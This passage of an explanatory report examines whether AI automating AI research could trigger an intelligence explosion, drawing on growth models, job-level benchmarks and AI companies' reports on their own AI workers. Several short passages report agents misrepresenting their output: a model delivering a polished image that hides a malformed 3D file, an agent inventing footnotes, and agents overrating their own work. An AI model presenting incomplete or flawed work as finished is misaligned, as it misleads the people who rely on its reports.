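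Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison using Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold increase.

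They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true increase was twofold, the gain was only about 4% per point. But an average since early 2025 can hide a recent rise, and they believe each point now adds more than it used to. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

The 15% threshold is as uncertain as the 9% estimate. It would be about 11% if the return to research were 1.39, as in the 17-month example, and about 31% if the return were only 0.5. Estimates of how fast software has improved range from about threefold to tenfold a year. If the tenfold figure were right and research effort had still only tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, which is already below the 9% estimate. The calculation gives some reason to think that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration, but it can't show how far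 away that point is.

Agreement among these studies is not independent confirmation, because Parker Whitfill is an author of this calibration and of both estimates of the model's inputs described above, and Chan and colleagues rely heavily on the same work.

AI companies could provide much better evidence. The most useful would be figures on how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI researchers. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the staff alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips would be a much weaker objection to an intelligence explosion.

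### Revenue that buys chips, and robots that make them

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. But companies that sell AI workers to employers can use the revenue to buy more chips. The fees a manufacturer pays for an AI clerk to match its invoices then help fund the experiments that produce a better clerk. AI workers might also design chips and, with robots, build the factories and data centres that AI needs.

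*When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) presents a general theory of how such loops combine. Cunningham and colleagues use it to show that the loops add to one another. Even if AI research can't sustain acceleration by itself, it may be able to with help from revenue, extra chips and new data.

In their formula, the strengths of the loops have to add up to more than 1. At 9% a point, the research loop has a strength of about 0.6 (0.09 times 6.5). The economic loops would have to supply the remaining 0.4, and nobody has estimated whether they do. AI companies' revenue is growing fast, but investors still pay for most of their spending, so the link between better AI and more computing power depends partly on what investors expect.

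Revenue matters most if computing power is a severe bottleneck. AI researchers working in secret would then soon run short of chips, and a company would need many paying customers to keep accelerating its research. Wide deployment of AI workers would come before an intelligence explosion and help cause it. If computing power is not much of a bottleneck, the explosion could happen while most employers still rely on human workers.

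In the short term, however, customers and researchers compete for the same chips. A company that uses 27% of its computing power to serve customers, the most that Anthropic could have used in the first half of 2026, has 73% left. Serving those customers leaves more for research only if it enables the company to increase its total computing power by more than 37%. That seems achievable within a year, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold annually. But if every company tries to expand at once, chips become more expensive.

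The best choice therefore depends on how soon a company expects an explosion. If it thinks its AI researchers are a few months from a breakthrough, it has a reason to turn customers away. If it expects progress to take years, it should serve them and buy more chips. If a company suddenly restricted sales of its best model while its computing power kept growing, that might be an early sign that it expected an explosion soon, although it could also have safety or commercial reasons.

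The hardware loops are slower than the software loop. A company can use a better model in its research almost immediately, but a chip factory or data centre can take years to build, and Ord thinks a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Robots might shorten these times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), considers a further stage in which AI and robots expand industry with little human labour, so that factories produce more robots and robots build more factories. Software research would then no longer be limited by a fixed stock of chips, but this stage requires machines that can do physical work.

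According to Chan and colleagues, the model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek shows that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate. This theoretical result doesn't show that companies will automate quickly enough or get the land, electricity and permits they need.

Because new data centres need permits, the public has some influence over this route. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Residents have no comparable opportunity to object when a company assigns chips it already owns to AI researchers.

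## Controlled tests of whether AI can do whole jobs

The growth models and the case for wide deployment both assume AI that can do a whole job, whether an AI researcher's or an accounts clerk's. Most tests of AI set smaller, well-defined problems that a computer can mark, and new models soon get nearly all of them right. A few research groups have tried to come closer to real employment. They give AI agents paid commissions, office assignments or open research questions, and ask people who know the work whether they would accept the result.

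### Paid freelance projects

The broadest of these tests is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs, animations, games and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An AI agent receives the client's written brief and files and must produce the finished work.

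Three people then compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote. The agent passes if its work is at least as good and a reasonable client would accept it. At the launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. These were mostly small jobs, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. Agents delivered eight seconds of video instead of eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. About one delivery in six had corrupt or unusable files.

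The best score has since risen very quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure appears in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's page about the model, and in the benchmark's own ranking of 10 November.

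Part of the rise in scores comes from better working conditions for the agents. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original spending limit as $30 a project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics chip if needed, and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. An employer could provide all of this too, so the higher scores are a fair guide to what AI can do, but they don't measure improvement in the models alone.

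Failed attempts also raise the cost of each acceptable result. More than five in six of Fable 5's attempts failed, so if it had used its full $150 limit on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950. The average freelancer charged $633. Actual spending was lower because most projects did not reach the limit, but a client would also have had to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

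Checking the work is difficult. The human judges spent an average of 11 minutes assessing work that had taken a freelancer an average of 29 hours. They agreed with one another 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judged well, because nearly all the AI's work failed when the benchmark launched, and judges who rejected every project would have agreed perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

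The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the judge passed two to three times as many projects as people did. One GPT-5.5 project shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and malformed, which could be seen only by opening the 3D file.

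The 41% score can't be read as the share of remote work AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues covered only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and left out projects that require talking to the client, working in a team or waiting months to see whether something worked. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article, reports the Center for AI Safety's claim that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The score has doubled at about that rate so far, but it can double only once more, to 83%, so the rate is little help in predicting how long AI will keep failing at the hardest projects.

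### Office assignments and computer use

AI does much better on OpenAI's GDPval, published in autumn 2025. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal brief or a spreadsheet, come from 44 occupations, and each takes an expert about seven hours. Experienced professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* reports that in the first results, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47% of comparisons. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still.

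GPT-5.2 passed on only 2.5% of the freelance projects. These projects involve far more video, design and 3D modelling than GDPval does, and AI was weak at that work. GDPval also leaves less for the AI to work out, because its instructions describe the desired result in detail. Windfall Trust suspects that this makes the models look more capable than they are. Employees seldom receive such complete instructions.

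OpenAI has since moved to GDPval v2, a harder internal version of the test. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than its predecessor. The figure is OpenAI's own claim about its own test, and it doesn't show how either model compares with a professional.

Much office work also depends on operating software designed for people. OSWorld tests this by giving an agent a desktop computer with ordinary programs, which the agent operates by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. A script then checks the state of the computer. When the test came out in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks, compared with about 72% for people. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, an update to the test's second edition.

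These percentages measure different things, because the newer score gives credit for partly finished tasks. An agent that did nine tenths of every task and finished none would score 90%. This can overstate the agent's usefulness to an employer, since an invoice that a clerk has entered but not approved is still unpaid. Comparisons between companies also need caution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced that model in September as the best in the world at using a computer, but the model comes last of five in Anthropic's table two months later, with 79.5%.

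### How long a task can AI complete?

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks several times, mostly with automatic scoring. The agent generally succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

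A horizon of five hours means that METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours. The model itself may finish in minutes. The people METR times are usually new to the project, and an employee who has maintained the same software for years might need far less than five hours, so the horizon can exaggerate how much of that employee's work the AI could do.

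By METR's measure, GPT-4 had a time horizon of a few minutes in 2023. Epoch AI gives 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2, both from late 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable, because its tasks are too short for the strongest models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks the model often fails as well as tasks it often completes. When a model solves nearly everything, the estimate depends on a handful of very long tasks. One more success or failure can then move it by many hours, and the true value could be 20 hours or 100.

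The choice of a 50% success rate also matters. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, and an employer would expect much better than 80% from a payroll clerk. If a model ran the same risk of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. The actual ratio was less than a tenth, so the model must have failed at a good many fairly short tasks.

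Time horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. Epoch AI cites a finding by METR that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking, so a five-hour horizon could shrink to about three minutes. The Center for AI Safety found that a time horizon made no sense for the freelance projects, because success did not fall as the human hours increased. Current models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or play-test a game, which a professional can do quickly. A long horizon in software is therefore relevant to AI research but is much weaker evidence about other jobs.

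### Experiments in real work

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. With AI they took 19% longer. They had expected to be 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less, although either difference could have been due to chance. The trial had become hard to run because programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so METR thought the true gain was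 larger.

Both trials measure how much AI helps a programmer, which is only indirect evidence about whether AI can replace one. But the first shows why a worker's own estimate of time saved is weak evidence, even when the worker is an expert who has just finished the task.

Kirgis and colleagues came closer to testing replacement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two papers are a tiny sample, and authors may judge a machine's work harshly when it takes a different approach from theirs. Still, the result is consistent with AI automating the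 work of research engineers before that of research scientists. AI companies that report how much of their code AI writes are describing engineering, the part of the job at which these agents succeeded.

Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026 and described the attempt in an Epoch AI article. He chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one.

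The first task was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but the site's forecasts differed widely from the real model's and some features were missing. The second task was to write an article from data he supplied. Claude's draft looked reasonable at first, but after two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments, it still had so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The third task was to copy a finished article into two publishing systems, which normally takes him about two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste. Another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

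Ho gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the website task by the end of 2026, 10% at the publishing task and 5% at the article. He expected the chance of success on each task to reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029. He found the article easier than the website, but thought AI would take longer to master it because developers have less to gain from improving AI's writing than its code, and writing quality is harder for them to measure.

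Epoch AI later extended the experiment to tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, held the models to the standards they apply to human colleagues. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later test, which included the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI is a small organisation whose staff do writing and analysis, so a call centre or an accounts department might get quite different results.

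### Why passing a task is not the same as doing a job

Ho's 40 comments on one article suggest how much an employee knows that nobody has written down. He had learned over many earlier articles which terms need explaining and how much evidence a claim requires. The accounts clerk has similar knowledge of suppliers and managers. A test usually puts everything the AI needs into one folder to make the comparison fair. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined the freelance projects, GDPval and a third benchmark, APEX-Agents. They expect AIs with better scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

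Real instructions are also incomplete. If a manager asks for "the usual report" and two versions exist, a good employee asks which one. HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice such gaps and ask a useful question. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed scores of 80% for the best model, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, and 65% for GPT-6 Astra. It also listed several models as solving about 99% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, including Fable 5.1, which at that time could complete only 18% of the freelance projects. AI is evidently much better at carrying out a clear request than at working out what someone wants.

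Responsibility is harder to test. While one agent was working on Ho's article, its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers. It wasn't sent, but Ho was watching and ready to step in. If an AI worker needs this kind of supervision, the employer still has to pay a person to provide it. Some newer tests do account for serious mistakes. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark on which a single invented citation reduces the whole assignment's score to zero.

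Small error rates add up over a long piece of work. Suppose that closing the month's accounts takes 20 steps and an AI clerk gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.98^20, or about 67%. It falls to 36% with 50 steps and 13% with 100. To get all 20 steps right 98% of the time, the clerk would need to make about one error in a thousand steps instead of one in fifty.

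People make mistakes too, but they notice and correct many of them. If the AI clerk caught half of its errors in time, its chance of closing the month correctly would rise from 67% to 82%. If it caught nine out of ten, the chance would be 96%, but its chance of getting through a year without a failed month would be only about 62%. An AI's ability to check its work is therefore worth as much to an employer as its ability to do it. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not tell whether their work was correct, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their work. This is why the reviewing agent helped in the July tests.

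An average score also doesn't show how consistent a model is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks. They measured whether an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task, copes with small changes in the wording or the tools, knows when it is likely to be wrong, and avoids severe errors. They found that reliability had improved much less than ability. OpenAI has since reported, in a figure repeated by IBTimes UK, that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly in all five attempts on a test of financial and business analysis from real spreadsheets and reports. An employer who asks the same kind of question every week would care more about that figure than about the average.

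Even an AI that passed every test of the current job might not replace the person doing it. Ho expects his work to shift to whatever AI still does badly. For example, Epoch AI's staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become listening to the answers and asking a good follow-up. He thinks work can keep shifting this way for a surprisingly long time. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, an essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing, calls Anthropic's model "almost" AGI, if the term means being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But it adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs.

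The essay's most ambitious trial was to tell Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of its owner's time a month. The model considered 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for sales representatives about public building projects, and read the agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. A year ago few people would have expected this much initiative from an agent. But most of the job is finding customers and keeping them happy for a year, which a test at a model's launch cannot cover.

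Workers could still lose jobs that AI can't do completely. A firm with ten accounts clerks could let AI handle the routine invoices and keep four people for the rest, cutting six jobs even though AI hadn't fully replaced any one clerk. The tests are therefore much better evidence against drop-in AI workers, which would need no supervision or reorganisation, than against large cuts in staff.

### Why old scores understate current systems

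Most published failures involve models that companies have already replaced. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, which passed on 8.3% of the freelance projects. Four months later, Fable 5.2 passed on almost five times as many. Ho's article-writing test used Opus 4.5, which passed on 3.75% of the freelance projects, and METR's first trial used tools from early 2025. Good experiments take time to plan, run and write up, so their results are nearly always about older AI.

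Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Ho expected time horizons to double about twice a year and reach roughly a day by December. Three months later, METR reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview.

Some old scores also understated what the models of the time could do. In the first round of freelance tests, GPT-5 passed on 1.7% of the projects using typed commands but only 0.8% using the mouse and screen. Ho spent less than an hour on each of his tasks and says that heavier users of AI might have got better results from the same models.

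A test that counts only finished work can hide progress for a long time. If an agent's floor plans improve from useless to nearly acceptable, its score stays at zero, but a small further improvement can then turn many failures into passes at once. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs of this in 2025. They also asked judges which of two AI deliveries came closer to success, and newer models generally did better even though every model failed at almost everything. The jump from 21% to 41% in a few weeks may partly have happened because many projects were just below the passing standard.

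The next model will not necessarily fix every remaining failure. Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the best score on the freelance projects, but in the same month it was one of the six models that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

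## What AI companies report about their own AI workers

AI companies were the first employers to use AI agents on a large scale, and their staff usually work with new models before outsiders can test them. Their records therefore cover newer systems than most published experiments do, and are the most direct evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. But the companies choose what to measure and publish, and most of their figures describe how much work AI does, which is easier to count than how much difference it makes.

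### How much of Anthropic's work Claude does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The 80% figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude and excludes scripts and experimental code, which the company's leaders include when they put the share at 90% or more.

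The share of code doesn't show who made the decisions. An engineer who specifies every detail and one who only names a goal can both end up with code that Claude wrote. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tries to capture this difference with a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June 2026:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up |
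| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | AI does large parts under close direction, and a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | AI leads, doing most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its research by examining Slack messages and other internal records. The company put 26% of the work at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

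Level 4 is close to what a manager expects of a capable employee, so the rise matters for whether AI can replace workers. But the index rates tasks one at a time, and an AI that leads a quarter of the work doesn't necessarily provide a quarter of an employee's value. Some of the rise may also come from tasks that were already near the top of level 3 and needed only slightly less direction to count as level 4.

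In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the internal platform Anthropic's staff use most. That is far fewer than the millions of AI workers that Epoch AI and Chan and colleagues think OpenAI's computers could run. The count covers only one platform at one company, but the gap may also mean that a developer runs out of useful tasks, or people to direct the agents, long before it runs out of hardware.

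Anthropic's figures on its own workforce suggest that human attention is already scarce. By August, agents were working six hours for every hour of employee work, but they spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If the six hours include the waiting, the agents were active for about 1.2 hours per employee hour. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. One engineer described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

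Anthropic's staff tripled in a year while it was using the agents, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. But junior recruits fell from 27% to 9% of its technical hires, and in April about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic was therefore using AI in place of some beginners while still hiring more technical staff overall. Its accounts department was processing more invoices with AI's help, which falls well short of replacing accounts clerks.

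### What OpenAI and Google report

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this, OpenAI meant a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

The word "intern" could suggest more independence than the system had. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. A task could therefore count as a success even if a person had corrected or rescued the work partway through. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 failed some of the tests in which OpenAI had it look for faults in research code. Experienced researchers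 can pass these tests in hours or days.

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he interprets OpenAI's results as showing little or no improvement on real research tasks, although its models were improving on other measures. If he is right, AI can save researchers a lot of time on engineering without getting much better at the parts of research that slow them down.

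Google was less specific, telling METR that AI helps with almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task". This shows that AI use is widespread, but the description would fit both a researcher who asks a chatbot one question a day and one who delegates whole experiments.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

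A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 people in its research teams, staff reported a fourfold gain, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

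Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Since no one would have spent that long on it, the fixes made Anthropic's service more reliable but did not add four years of research.

*My picture of the present in AI* describes AI-written code as generally sloppier and less reliable than code by human engineers, and says that often nobody fully understands how it fits into a larger system. This does less harm in AI research than it would in a bank, because many experiments are small and self-contained. But many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code had become as good as human code by mid-2026.

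Even if AI wrote perfect code, it would speed up only part of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer spends half the day writing code and the other half planning, reviewing and waiting for results. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the same work takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 56% of a day, so the engineer works only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic already faces this limit because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

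The effect of faster engineers on AI progress is harder to estimate because experiments also need computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that AI progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast, and thinks a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project implies around eight times. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about fortyfold if the gain was fourfold. Depending on which estimate is right, the same staff poll could mean that progress had nearly doubled or had hardly changed.

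Staff surveys are also an unreliable starting point. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

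### Can Claude decide what to work on?

As AI takes over the writing and testing of code, progress depends more on choosing which experiments to run. Anthropic looked for evidence that Claude can do this, using real research sessions from early 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done.

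Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, about five months newer, 64% of the time. But Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher could have done better. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. Claude might therefore be useful for spotting a colleague's mistakes well before anyone would want it to direct the research.

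In a more ambitious trial, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the performance gap between the weak supervisor alone and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

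The agents designed all the experiments themselves, which goes beyond the usual role of an assistant. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The trial is good evidence that AI can search for a solution when it can measure success, but weaker evidence that it can work out what is worth measuring.

### Has progress itself sped up?

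The best evidence comes from an outside investigation, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

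METR's main calculation used Anthropic's own index of benchmark results and gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra AI assistance. That assistance would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, rather than twice as fast.

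Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical report released with the model in September, found that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later card for Haiku 5.5 raised this to 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher still because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

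Public data look different, possibly because they leave out these unreleased models. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, which Epoch AI links to models trained to reason at length. That change came well before AI wrote much of the companies' code. Since then the best models have improved at a steady pace, about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's later trend. Anthropic could also have sped up without raising the best score much if it had started behind its rivals.

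Other explanations for the jump are less flattering. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores there more than in independent tests. It also suggests that Mythos Preview may owe part of its lead to being unusually large, in which case the jump could be temporary. METR's analysis of computing power is evidence against model size explaining the whole acceleration, but METR accepts that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also thinks progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

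A doubled pace is still much slower than an intelligence explosion. Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power, so the doubling doesn't show that it has passed the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, estimated earlier at a 15% gain in research productivity per index point. Staff told METR that AI still contributed mainly by assisting researchers, not by working fully autonomously. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

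### Who checks the figures?

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of what METR considered its most informative evidence. Readers therefore have to rely heavily on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that removing them made METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

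The companies also have reasons to prefer high or low figures. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may pay more for a company whose product helps build its successor. But a high figure can also strengthen calls for regulation or trigger a company's own safety rules. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

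Using the company's own models as judges adds another source of error. Claude judged which suggestions were better in the test of research judgement, and it also judges which coding sessions count as successful. It might favour work that resembles its own. The low score on the 127 strong human choices shows that it doesn't always do so, but it would be more convincing if outside researchers marked a sample of the same cases.

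Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of research automation depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. They recommend tracking three kinds of evidence: general measures of AI ability, benchmarks of AI research, and signs of automation inside companies. Epoch AI's list of research tasks has more than sixty entries, such as monitoring a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong, so it could reveal weaknesses that a rising average hides. Epoch AI acknowledges its ratings are subjective, and that future AI might make progress without doing the tasks people do now.

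Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report to the government and to independent auditors. The reports would cover the breakdown of research spending needed for the growth models, the fraction of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of improvement in algorithms, who oversees the AI systems, and what incidents have occurred. Researchers have also proposed recording how staff divide their time, which would show whether AI frees people for research or keeps them busy supervising it.

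More data might not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues point out that experts start from different assumptions about how research works, so they could look at the same figures and still disagree about whether an explosion is coming. For example, a rise from 26% to 60% in the share of work that Claude leads would alarm someone who expects Claude to lead the rest soon, but someone who thinks the remaining tasks are the bottleneck would expect little change in the pace of research.

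Direct access would at least let outsiders choose their own questions. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. OpenAI has promised to do the same. The public will learn less if the companies can remove the evaluators' most important evidence before publication, as Anthropic did with METR's.

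## What earlier technologies, costs and laws suggest about the speed of adoption

AI companies can put a new model to work on the day they finish it, and their staff know how to use it. Ordinary employers, such as manufacturers, have neither advantage. How quickly they take on AI workers affects how soon the dangers of wide deployment could arise. Human-level AI has not yet spread through any economy, so most arguments about how fast it would spread start from earlier inventions, especially electricity.

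### Electric motors and computers

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. The economic historian Paul David traces the spread of electric motors through American factories in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000). Electric motors supplied well under 0.5% of the mechanical power in manufacturing at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Their share passed half only in the 1920s. Manufacturing productivity also surged in the 1920s, some forty years after Edison's first stations opened.

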